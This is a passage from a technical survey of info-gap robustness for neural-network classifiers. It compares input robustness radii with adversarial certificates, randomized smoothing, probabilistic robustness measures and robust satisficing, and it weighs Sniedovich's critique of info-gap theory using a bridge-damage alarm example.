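Passing intervals through the training process would avoid the repeated training, but the dependency problem gets worse with every step. Suppose gradient descent updates a single weight $w$ to $w - 0.1w$, and $w$ starts anywhere between $-1$ and 1. Each update shrinks this range by 10%, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $w$ as independent, so it subtracts $[-0.1,\ 0.1]$ from $[-1,\ 1]$ and gets $[-1.1,\ 1.1]$. After 80 steps, the computed range extends to about 2,000 on either side of zero, while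 the true range extends to about 0.0002.

Betancourt and colleagues had a similar difficulty when one version of their training diverged after about 80 iterations. In interval Adam, they replaced some intervals with their midpoints to reduce the divergence. This helps the training finish, but the resulting intervals no longer contain the weights of every network that the uncertain data could have produced.

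An engineer can still retrain the network on a limited number of altered training sets, for example with some labels changed or one sensor's readings shifted. Like a search for misclassified inputs, this can establish an upper bound on the robustness but not a lower bound.

The same kind of uncertainty affects the choice of which data to collect. In *Paradox of Optimal Learning*, Ben-Haim and Cogan consider an engineer who wants to measure an unknown function at a limited number of points. The best plan puts more points where the function changes quickly, but the engineer doesn't know where that is before measuring. Ben-Haim and Cogan propose choosing the plan that stays acceptably close to the best one over the widest range of possible functions. For a damage classifier, this would mean choosing which loads, temperatures and types of damage to record before knowing which will be hardest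 for the network.

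## How does the radius compare with adversarial certificates and probabilistic measures?

The info-gap radius of a correct prediction is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, call a network adversarially robust at a recording if it classifies the recording correctly and has no adversarial example within a given distance. If distance is measured as the largest error in any one feature, the inputs within that distance form the info-gap box.

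A certificate is a proof that a network is robust in this sense at a given distance. The certified radius is the largest distance at which a particular method can prove this, so the radius from interval propagation is a certified radius.

The two fields also share a measure of accuracy over a test set. If $r_i$ is the radius of recording $i$, the worst-case accuracy at any $h>0$ is

$$A(h) = \frac{\text{number of recordings with } r_i \ge h}{N}$$

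When $A(h)$ is computed from certified radii instead of true ones, it is called certified accuracy, so Worden and colleagues' graph of worst-case accuracy against $h$ is a certified-accuracy curve. An attack gives only an upper limit on $A(h)$. Mu and Lim warn that the success rate depends on the attack as well as on the network, so ranking networks by their accuracy under attack may differ from the true ranking.

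### Differences in how people use the curve

The radius doesn't depend on whether the error comes from an attacker or an unknown environment, but the source of the error affects which sets are sensible. Adversarial research usually assumes changes too small for a person to notice. A drifting sensor can produce errors that anyone would notice, and an engineer may want a wide interval for that sensor and narrow ones for the rest.

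Adversarial tests also tend to fix $h$ in advance and report the accuracy, as in Kaulen's tests with pixel errors of up to 2/255. An info-gap analyst fixes the accuracy and solves for $h$. Both results come from the same curve of accuracy against $h$, but a test at one $h$ can't show whether two networks' curves cross, as those of the wing networks did. The difference is one of practice rather than theory, since some adversarial methods also solve for a radius.

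The info-gap work on neural networks began independently of research on adversarial examples. The wing experiments date from 2006, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, trace the discovery of adversarial examples to work published in 2014. It's less clear whether the two fields have stayed separate. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, cite no info-gap research, and neither do Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, whose definition of robustness closely resembles Ben-Haim's. But two papers are a small sample, and a proper check would also include what info-gap researchers have cited since 2014.

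### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for tight bounds. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning class when the noise in each feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is above one half, the vote can't change for any error whose straight-line length is less than

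$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The alarm with the score $2x_1+x_2$ shows where the formula comes from. Its score for the damaged bridge is 4 and its threshold is 3. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ in each feature gives the score a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt5$, or about 0.56, so the threshold is 1.79 standard deviations away and the alarm sounds 96.3% of the time. The formula converts 96.3% back to 1.79 and multiplies it by $\sigma$, which gives about 0.45. This equals the alarm's true radius for circular sets because the alarm's boundary is a straight line. For any other boundary with the same $p$, the smoothed classifier's radius is at least as large, so the formula never overstates that radius for any network.

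The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the engineer has to deploy the smoothed classifier. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the analyst estimates $p$ from samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same class, the analyst can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above 0.99993. That gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence.

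The formula also measures an error by its straight-line distance, whereas a box limits the error in each feature separately. With $d$ features, the corners of a box of size $h$ lie at a distance of $h\sqrt d$ from its centre, so a radius of $R$ guarantees only a box of size $R/\sqrt d$. For the alarm's two features this gives 0.32, close to the true value of 0.33. For a colour photograph with 3,072 values, the analyst has to divide $R$ by about 55.

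### The probability of failure under stated noise

A certificate covers every error in the set, however unlikely. Wang and colleagues define the probabilistic robustness of a prediction as the chance that it stays correct when the error $\delta$ comes from a stated distribution $\omega$:

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(C(\tilde x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The probability of a miss depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each of the alarm's two features can be off by up to 0.5, which is more than the alarm's radius of 1/3. If every error in that range is equally likely for each feature, the alarm misses the damage 6.25% of the time when the two errors are independent and 16.7% of the time when they are always equal. If both features always read 0.5 too low, it misses every time. All three distributions stay within the 0.5 limit, so an engineer who knows only that limit can't tell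 which miss rate applies.

The main advantage of probabilistic measures is that sampling works for a network of any size. If none of $n$ random errors causes a mistake, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Showing at this confidence level that a prediction fails less than 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a mistake. Mu and Lim object that such a guarantee requires somebody to justify two more numbers, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence level, and that the result is harder to interpret.

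### When the noise distribution is unknown

Wang and colleagues try to avoid having to state a distribution by looking for the worst one in an allowed set. They prove that the lowest accuracy over such a set lies between the worst-case accuracy and the accuracy under any distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same error for a given input, the lowest accuracy equals the worst-case accuracy. An info-gap analyst who chooses no distribution therefore gets the same number as one who considers every distribution inside the box.

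A smaller set of distributions gives a less pessimistic number. Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to generate mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions whose noise lowers the score of the correct class relative to the other classes. They keep the noise inside the box and measure how often the classifier stays correct on test images. The table shows their results for four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with pixel errors of up to 16/255, as a percentage of the images that each network classifies correctly without noise.

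| Network | Uniform noise | Trained noise | Three-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 5.8% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| WideResNet50 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 6.9% |

A different network does best in each column. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the accuracy of all four networks to 0.01% or less, so worst-case accuracy at this horizon can't distinguish them. An info-gap analyst would have to compare them at smaller horizons, where some predictions stay correct. For example, ResNet18's accuracy under a ten-step attack was 35% at 4/255.

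Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it is lower than the figures for ordinary noise, but the true minimum accuracy could be lower still because the search can miss the worst distribution. For ResNet18, noise that didn't depend on the image reduced accuracy to 73.3%, while noise that could depend on the image reduced it only to 84.2%. The generator in the second search could have ignored the image and produced the same noise as the first, so the second search missed the true minimum by at least 10.9 points. The 76.3% in the table comes from noise that depended on both the image and its class, but noise that depended on the class alone reduced accuracy to 64.9%.

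### Robustness curves under Gaussian noise

Levene and Harris treat the network as a black box and draw a curve that looks much like an info-gap curve. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and find the error level that the network does not exceed in 95% of trials. They repeat this as the noise rises from zero to one standard deviation of each feature, in steps of 0.01, and divide the results by the network's error without noise. They measure error as the mean squared error, or a version of it for predicted class probabilities.

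The networks were tested on five datasets, two of which had only 31 data points that were used for both training and testing. The curves were compared by fitting a standard S-shaped function to each one, rescaling the functions to run from 0 to 1, and calculating an overall robustness index. The network that predicts cancer deaths ranked first with 0.99, and the heart-disease classifier ranked fourth with 0.28.

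An engineer who set a requirement, such as that the error may at most double, would rank the models in almost the opposite order. The cancer-deaths network's error doubles at a noise level of 0.05, sooner than any of the others, while the heart-disease classifier's error hasn't doubled even at 1. This difference doesn't show in the index because rescaling removes the height of the curves, and the fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the original error.

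A limit of double the starting error is also easier to meet for a network that starts with a large error. The heart-disease classifier starts with an error of 0.106 and the breast-cancer classifier with 0.020. At a noise level of 1, their errors on the fitted curves are about 0.21 and 0.11 respectively, so the breast-cancer classifier is still more accurate.

| Measure | What the user must assume | Cost | Output |
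|---|---|---|---|
| Info-gap radius or certificate | The shape of the error set | About 40 evaluations per recording with interval bounds, often far more for an exact answer | A radius with a proof |
| Randomized smoothing | Gaussian noise for the vote, which the user chooses | Thousands of evaluations per recording, and a noisy vote in service | A radius for the smoothed classifier, at a stated confidence |
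| Probability under stated noise | The full distribution of errors | About 3,000 evaluations to show a failure rate below 0.1% | A failure probability, at a stated confidence |
| Wang and colleagues' estimator | A box and a family of distributions | Training a noise generator, then sampling | An estimate of the lowest accuracy, without a guarantee |
| Levene and Harris's curves | Gaussian noise scaled to each feature | Repeated runs of the test set at 101 noise levels | The error level that 95% of trials stay within |

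### Does a larger tolerance mean a more trustworthy prediction?

All of these measures describe how a network responds to input errors, but someone who has just received an output wants to know whether it's right. Detavernier and De Bock tested whether predictions that tolerate larger errors are more often correct, but the errors they considered were in the classifier's own probabilities rather than in its input.

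Their method needs a generative classifier, which learns a joint probability $p(c,x)$ for every combination of a class and a set of features, then picks the class with the highest one. They surround $p$ with all the mixtures

$$(1-h)\,p + h\,p^*$$

where $p^*$ can be any distribution at all. (They write $\varepsilon$ for $h$.) This set contains only $p$ at $h=0$ and grows until $h=1$, so it is an info-gap model for a quantity with built-in limits.

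The robustness of a prediction is the horizon at which some mixture first changes the predicted class. The most harmful $p^*$ puts all its probability on the observed features together with the runner-up class. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, the prediction changes when $h = (1-h)\Delta$, which gives

$$\hat h = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

For example, suppose one set of features has joint probabilities of 0.03 with "damaged" and 0.01 with "undamaged". The classifier gives damage a probability of 75%, and the robustness is about 0.02. A rarer set of features has joint probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001. The classifier gives damage a probability of 90%, but the robustness is only 0.0008. This measure therefore penalises unusual inputs, whose learned probabilities may be based on very few examples.

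Detavernier and De Bock call this the global measure. They also define a local one for naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that the features are independent within each class. The local measure perturbs the probability of each class and of each feature separately, so every alternative model is also a naive Bayes classifier.

The experiments compared both measures with five common uncertainty measures, including the classifier's own probability for its chosen class, on artificial data with three classes and four features. The training sets had 25, 50 or 100 examples, and up to 40% of the training distribution came from a random distribution unrelated to the test data. There were 100 classifiers for each combination of training set size and random share. Each measure was used to rank 1,000 test predictions from most to least reliable, and the comparison was based on the accuracy of the top-ranked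 predictions.

With 100 examples and no shift, the robustness measures were competitive with the uncertainty measures. As the training sets shrank or the shift grew, rankings by uncertainty got worse, while rankings by robustness held up well until the most extreme combination of small training sets and large shift. Robustness also gave more consistent results across training sets. These findings fit earlier work. A 2014 abstract by De Bock and two colleagues, shown in his slides *Robustness Quantification* (2025), reports a strong correlation between robustness and accuracy on images of facial movements and on several public datasets.

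The results on real data are less clear. In the workshop paper *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) found no clear winner on 14 benchmark datasets. Averaging each prediction's position in the two rankings, with weights fitted to the training data, usually gave the best result or came close.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets. They scored each measure by progressively rejecting the predictions it rated least reliable and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. The local robustness measure scored highest on 6 datasets for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests, which are related to decision trees. When they cut the training data to 50 examples and corrupted 20% of the feature values, it scored highest on 9 datasets for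 naive Bayes.

These counts make the advantage look larger than it is, because many of the differences are small. With naive Bayes on one of the two student-performance datasets, for example, the local measure scored 94.4% and the best uncertainty measure scored 93.8%. The standard results also come from one split of each dataset, so some of the wins may be due to chance.

The global measure did well on artificial data but badly on several real datasets. On a set of heart scans with 22 features, it scored 57%, while the best uncertainty measure scored 95%. The example above shows a likely reason. The global measure ranks the common input first, although the model's own probabilities imply a one in four chance of error on that input, compared with one in ten on the rare input.

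None of this shows that a large input radius makes a prediction more likely to be correct. An ordinary neural network learns the probability of each class given the input and has no joint distribution to perturb. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) proposes a new measure for such models, but the measure still concerns uncertainty in the model rather than errors in a sensor.

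Engineers could run the same experiment with the input radius by ranking test predictions by radius and checking whether the top-ranked ones are more accurate. For a linear classifier with two classes, this ranking would match the softmax ranking, because the radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by a constant, and the softmax value rises with the same distance. In a neural network, the slope of the score varies across inputs, so the radius could add information.

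It could also mislead. Suppose the bridge is undamaged, with features $(0.5,\ 0.4)$, but a faulty sensor reports the first feature as 50. The alarm's score rises from 1.4 to 100.4, so the alarm sounds. It would keep sounding under any further error of up to 32 in each feature, about 100 times the error that the correct prediction for the damaged bridge can tolerate. A generative classifier trained on data with few such readings would give the same prediction a global robustness close to zero.

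## Can a model be trained to tolerate the widest shift in its data?

An input radius covers errors in one recording, but after a hard winter the whole mix of recordings from a bridge may differ from the training data. Robust satisficing is a way to train a model for such changes. The user sets an acceptable average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The method then picks the model with the lowest "fragility", which is how fast the loss can rise above that level as the data move away from the training distribution.

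### Fragility and the info-gap radius

Let $\hat P$ be the reference distribution, usually the training data, and let $d(P,\hat P)$ be the distance from it to another distribution $P$. Write $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta]$ for the average loss on data from $P$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\tau$ for the acceptable loss. The fragility of the model is

$$k_\tau(\theta)=\min\{\,k\ge 0:\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\theta]\le \tau+k\,d(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } P\,\}$$

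At distance zero, this condition requires a training loss of at most $\tau$. At larger distances, a fragility of 0.3 means that the loss can exceed the target by at most 0.3 per unit of distance, however large the shift.

The distributions within distance $h$ of $\hat P$ also form an info-gap model. A machine learning model's info-gap robustness is the largest $h$ at which its average loss is at most $\tau$ on every distribution within that distance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a widely studied alternative, fixes $h$ in advance and minimizes the worst average loss over the distributions within $h$.

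Robustness and fragility can rank models differently. Suppose that at distance $d$, which can't exceed 1, model A loses at most $0.10+0.5d$ and model B at most $0.15+0.3d$. With a target of 0.20, A is sure to meet it up to a distance of 0.20 and B only up to 0.167, so A is more robust. But at $d=1$, A's loss can exceed the target by 0.40 and B's by 0.25. These excesses are also the models' fragilities, so robust satisficing picks B, the less fragile model.

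| Target loss | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Fragility of A | Fragility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At a target of 0.15, robust satisficing even picks a model with no info-gap robustness. The two methods disagree because fragility also depends on the loss at distances beyond the radius. If the operator would take the classifier out of service once its loss passed the target, any further loss wouldn't matter, and A would be the better choice at a target of 0.20. If the classifier will stay in service regardless, B may be better, since its loss is lower at every distance above 0.25.

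Fragility has no radius for the user to choose, but it still depends on which shifts are possible. If $d$ couldn't exceed 0.22, the fragilities at a target of 0.20 would be about 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B, and the two criteria would agree. An analyst who has drawn the whole robustness curve can calculate fragility from it. If $\hat h(r_c)$ is the robustness at a looser limit $r_c$, then the fragility is the largest value of

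$$\frac{r_c-\tau}{\hat h(r_c)}$$

over all the limits above $\tau$ that some possible shift can reach.

An engineer could train for the widest tolerable shift by using DRO repeatedly. They would train a model at one radius, check whether its worst-case loss meets the target, and then raise or lower the radius by bisection. With a neural network, training may not find the best weights at each radius, so the search could settle on a radius that is too small.

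### The link to info-gap theory

In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) trace the idea back to Herbert Simon. They call a 2011 article by Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso "seminal" and credit it with describing robust satisficing as finding a design that satisfices and maximizes robustness to uncertainty. They say Long, Sim and Zhou turned robust satisficing into an optimization problem in 2023. Later papers take their definition of fragility from Long, Sim and Zhou.

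Two of those later papers, *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) and *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026), don't cite Ben-Haim. Li, Xu and Zhan present the method as an answer to DRO, which can be too conservative and has a radius that is hard to choose. The method has a documented link to info-gap theory through its name and aim, but its formula is different, and the later literature treats it mainly as a rival to DRO. These citations don't show how much Long and colleagues themselves took from Ben-Haim.

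### Shifts that move the data

The meaning of fragility depends on the distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For linear regression with absolute errors, moving a data point's features by one unit changes the prediction by at most the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|$. If only the features can move, Li and colleagues show that robust satisficing reduces to

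$$\min_\theta \|\theta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{training loss}\le\tau$$

This is closely related to weight decay, which the engineers used when they trained the wing networks.

It also means that the chosen model usually has no info-gap robustness at the target. The method shrinks the weights until the training loss rises to $\tau$, unless weights of zero already meet the target. Once the loss is at $\tau$, any shift in a harmful direction pushes it above $\tau$.

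*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a one-number example. The data always have the value $z=1$, the model has a single weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. Ordinary training picks $x=1$, which gives zero loss. If the user accepts a loss of 0.1, robust satisficing picks $x=0.9$. The table shows what happens if the data then move to another value.

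| New value of $z$ | Loss with $x=1$ | Loss with $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

At the target of 0.1, the ordinary model tolerates a shift of 0.1 in either direction, while the robust satisficing model tolerates none. The robust satisficing model does better after a large shift in either direction, but after a moderate shift it does better in only one direction.

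The main theorem in the 2026 paper explains this pattern. Let $J$ be the lowest average loss that any model can achieve before the shift, and let $\epsilon$ be the extra training loss that the user accepts. The result, slightly rearranged, is that with high probability

$$\text{loss after the shift}\ \le\ J+\epsilon+k_\tau\,d+\text{sampling error}$$

For ordinary training, the corresponding limit is $J+L\,d$ plus a sampling error, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which any model's loss can change as the data move. The user accepts an added $\epsilon$ in exchange for a slower rise, because $k_\tau$ is never larger than $L$. Apart from sampling error, this lowers the limit when $(L-k_\tau)\,d$ exceeds $\epsilon$, which happens at distances above 1 in the one-number example. The theorem assumes bounded data, a bounded loss and a finite $L$. It compares upper limits, so a lower limit doesn't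 prove the actual loss is lower.

The 2024 bound also covers shifted data, but accepting more training loss only makes it worse, so it gives no reason to do so. Its sampling error also shrinks very slowly when the data have many dimensions. With nine dimensions, halving that error takes about 512 times as many examples, compared with four times as many in the 2026 bound, regardless of dimension.

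The 2024 experiments used simulated linear regressions rather than neural networks. Robust satisficing did about as well as ordinary training after small shifts, and almost always did better once the true weights had shrunk by more than 12.5%. But a method that favours small weights handles shrinking better than any other change. Li and colleagues say they chose this kind of shift because robust methods tend to produce smoother weights. If the true weights had grown instead, ordinary training would probably have done better.

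The choice between DRO and robust satisficing depends on what the user knows about the shift. Li and colleagues (2026) find that DRO has the advantage when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and that robust satisficing can have a tighter bound when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. They tested these claims on stock ordering and inventory problems, again without neural networks.

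Saday and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in a simulation of insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes. Their algorithm, RoBOS, repeatedly chooses a dose without knowing exactly how much carbohydrate the patient has eaten. It models blood glucose with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an error range at each point, and picks the dose with the lowest estimated fragility. The target was a glucose level within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. A DRO algorithm could do better when it was given the exact size of the patient's estimation error, but RoBOS did better when that figure was too high or too low.

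RoBOS also has a guarantee for shifts of any size. Its total shortfall against a benchmark grows more slowly than the number of decisions, if the target is achievable under the reference distribution and the unknown function is smooth enough. However, the benchmark is $\tau$ minus the lowest achievable fragility times the size of the shift (here a higher outcome is better), so after a large shift an algorithm can match it and still miss the patient's target by a wide margin.

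### Shifts that change the mix

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another way to measure a shift. It measures how much the proportions of existing examples change, and it is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that the training data lack. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, show that the fragility is then the smallest $k$ for which

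$$k\,\log\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\ell_i/k}\Big)\le\tau$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$. The exponential gives extra weight to the examples that the model handles worst.

Suppose 90% of the recordings come from an undamaged bridge and have a loss of 0.05 each, while the other 10% come from a damaged one and have a loss of 0.50. The average loss is 0.095, and it reaches the target of 0.15 when the damaged share rises to 22%. The ratio of excess loss to KL divergence is largest at a damaged share of about 39%, where the loss is 0.076 above the target and the divergence is 0.29. The fragility is this largest ratio, about 0.26. If every recording came from a damaged bridge, the excess loss would be 0.35, but the divergence would be 2.3 and the ratio only 0.15, so the shift that raises the loss most can be quite different from the one that sets the fragility.

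With this distance, the selected model keeps some info-gap robustness. A small change in the mix raises the average loss roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A model whose average loss is already at the target therefore has infinite fragility, unless its loss is the same on every example.

The guarantee covers only new mixtures of what is already in the training data. If the engineers have no recordings from a hard frost, they cannot use a low KL fragility to predict how the classifier will perform in one.

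### Tests with neural networks

The formula above can also be used to train a network. For a chosen $k$, Yan and colleagues train the network to minimize the average of $e^{(\ell_i-\tau)/k}$. If the resulting average is at most 1, that $k$ is achievable, and they try a smaller one. Each value of $k$ needs its own training run.

They trained a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, on versions of CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 in which some classes had many more images than others. The test sets had the same number of images in each class. For these experiments they used a variant that protects only against changes in the class proportions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all classes and, after the slash, accuracy on the worst class.

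| Dataset and imbalance | Ordinary training | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 to 1 | 74.9% / 65.8% | 76.3% / 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 52.0% / 14.7% | 61.8% / 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1 | 40.3% / 2.0% | 41.9% / 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 24.8% / 0% | 27.8% / 0% |

The gain on the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 is large, but the main comparison leaves out a simple remedy, which is to give every class equal weight during training to match the test set's even mix. Some of the gain may therefore be available without robust satisficing. On CIFAR-100 with the stronger imbalance, every method tested, including robust satisficing, misclassified every image in its worst class.

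Cetinkaya and colleagues average the class probabilities from eight existing language models and train only the eight weights in that average. Their method, RSE, picks the weights that give the lowest fragility to changes in the class proportions. They tested it on film reviews with five grades (SST-5), questions of six types (TREC), online comments that may be toxic (CivilComments) and news headlines from later years than the training data (HuffPost).

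| Test | Ordinary weights | DRO | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, no shift | 52.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| SST-5, only the hardest class | 28.3% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| TREC, only the hardest class | 67.1% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments, worst demographic group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| HuffPost, worst year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

On SST-5, RSE scores 8 percentage points higher than ordinary weights under the most extreme shift and 4.9 points lower when there is no shift. It starts to do better than ordinary weights once the share of test reviews drawn from an extra supply of the hardest class reaches a point somewhere between 31% and 45%. Its gains are smaller under naturally occurring shifts, at 2.9 points for comments and 0.4 for headlines.

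The extreme tests are also unusual, because a classifier that always predicted the hardest class would score 100% on them. An operator who expects a mild shift would do better with ordinary weights on SST-5, or with a lower target for RSE. Cetinkaya and colleagues deliberately set their targets near the highest feasible values, which favours performance under severe shifts.

That choice also makes it hard to compare RSE with the method of Yan and colleagues, which scored 28.8% on the hardest SST-5 class. Cetinkaya and colleagues gave that method a target only 10% above the ordinary loss, so part of the 7.5-point difference may come from the target rather than the algorithm. RSE's gains in average accuracy over the best single model in each ensemble were smaller, at 2.8 points on TREC and 0.4 to 0.6 points on the other three datasets.

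## Which objections to info-gap theory apply to neural networks?

Fragility and the robustness radius both start from a nominal value, such as a training distribution or a recorded input. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that this is the wrong way to deal with severe uncertainty, and he calls info-gap theory "voodoo decision-making". Some of his criticism matters little when the uncertainty is a small error in a recorded input, but much more when the classifier has to work in conditions that nobody has recorded.

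### Is info-gap robustness a new idea?

The radius of stability is the size of the largest ball around a nominal value within which a system stays stable. The concept dates from about 1960. Sniedovich, in *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, defines it, in the notation used here, as

$$\max\{\,h\ge 0 : u\in P(q)\ \text{ for every } u\in U(h,\tilde u)\,\}$$

where $P(q)$ is the set of values for which the system $q$ is stable. If "stable" means that the reward meets the requirement, then $P(q)=\{u : R(q,u)\ge r_c\}$, and the formula becomes the info-gap robustness. The proof consists of that substitution.

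Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is an instance of maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced into decision theory in the 1940s. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{s\in S(d)} f(d,s)$$

To get info-gap robustness from this, let the option $d$ be a horizon $h$ and let the unknown state $s$ be any $u$ in $U(h,\tilde u)$. Set the payoff $f$ to $h$ if $R(q,u)\ge r_c$ and to zero otherwise. The worst payoff at a given horizon is then $h$ if every member of the set meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. The largest worst payoff is therefore the largest horizon at which every member meets the requirement, which is $\hat h(q,r_c)$. To choose the decision $q$ at the same time, let the option be the pair $(q,h)$.

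Ben-Haim had claimed that info-gap theory was more novel than this suggests. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* quotes Ben-Haim's 2006 book, which calls the theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), Ben-Haim placed his concept of robustness in a tradition that includes Wald.

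*Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) criticised the use of the radius of stability for severe uncertainty. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012), published in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, replied that the criticism missed the point. In Ben-Haim's view, min-max (his name for worst-case analysis) suits an analyst who knows a meaningful limit on the error and asks how bad the outcome can get within it, while info-gap suits one who doesn't know the limit and asks how large the error can get before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He says the two methods sometimes, but not always, recommend the same action.

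The bridge alarms show how min-max and info-gap can disagree. For the damaged bridge, the lowest score is $4-3h$ for the two-feature alarm and $3.5-h$ for the one-feature alarm. If the engineers know that no feature is off by more than 0.2, the lowest scores are 3.4 and 3.3, so min-max picks the two-feature alarm. If they don't know the limit and need a score of at least 3, the robustness values are 0.33 and 0.5, so info-gap picks the one-feature alarm. With a known limit of 0.4, the lowest scores are 2.8 and 3.1, so both methods pick the one-feature alarm.

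This example doesn't contradict Sniedovich's theorem, because he and Ben-Haim consider different maximin problems. Ben-Haim's comparison uses the score as the payoff and a fixed set of errors. In the derivation above, the payoff is the horizon, and the analyst chooses the set's size.

The equivalence is mostly convenient for someone with a trained network, because verification tools built without reference to info-gap theory can compute the radius. The theorem undermines a claim to originality, but it doesn't show that the radius is useless. The same substitution turns every adversarial certificate into a bound on a radius of stability, and whether that bound is useful depends on what the engineer wants to know.

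### A radius around a doubtful estimate

Sniedovich's main objection is that info-gap analysis is local. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* he describes severe uncertainty as combining a poor estimate, a vast range of possible values and no information about which values are likely. A radius of stability depends only on the neighbourhood of the estimate. He calls everything further away "No Man's Land" because it has no effect on the result.

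Suppose a damaged bridge gave a reading of 5 on a mild day, but the same damage could give any reading from 0 to 100 in other weather. Network A recognises the damage for readings between 4 and 6, and network B for every reading above 4.5. Network A has a robustness of 1 and network B only 0.5, although A is right across 2% of the range and B across more than 95%. A is the better choice if 5 is a good estimate of the next reading, but its higher robustness is a poor reason to choose it if 5 is little more than a guess.

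Ben-Haim denies that info-gap is a local theory. He argues that a small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while a large one justifies it over a wide range. He is right that the objection depends on the size of the radius. A network that recognised the damage at every reading from 0 to 100 would eliminate the No Man's Land. But an analyst has to judge whether a robustness of 1 is large, which in this example requires knowing how far the weather can move the reading.

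Some users of the theory have tried to close this gap with extra assumptions. According to Sniedovich, two papers from 2009 and 2010 in effect treat values near the estimate as more likely, and another from 2009 requires the estimate to be "reasonable". Hayes, Barry and colleagues object to such additions in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), a review of the theory's use in ecology. They call the appeal to plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise", in a passage quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013).

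A recorded input with a small sensor error easily meets the condition that the estimate be reasonable, because the nominal value is a measurement and the manufacturer may state the sensor's accuracy. Sniedovich himself says that the radius of stability has worked well for decades for analysing small perturbations. A classifier's test set also provides hundreds of nominal values instead of one, so the analysis covers the neighbourhoods of many recordings.

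There is even a reason to prefer a local analysis here. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so an analyst could let every pixel in an image take any value between them. Any image could then turn into any other, and every network that uses more than one class would have a worst-case accuracy of zero. The analysis couldn't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. It would also count correct answers as mistakes, because it would keep the recorded label even when the image no longer showed the same thing. If a picture of a 3 turned into a picture of an 8, the analysis would treat 8 as the wrong answer.

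An unfamiliar operating condition is much closer to the case that Sniedovich describes. The test recordings may all come from mild days, and then even hundreds of neighbourhoods are all centred on mild-day readings. Suppose a hard frost lowers the first feature of the damaged bridge by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, moving the input from $(1.5,\ 1)$ to $(0.9,\ 1.6)$. Both alarms have a threshold of 3. The two-feature alarm, which has a robustness of 0.33, gives this input a score of 3.4 and sounds. The one-feature alarm gives it 2.9 and fails to sound, even though its robustness is higher, at 0.5.

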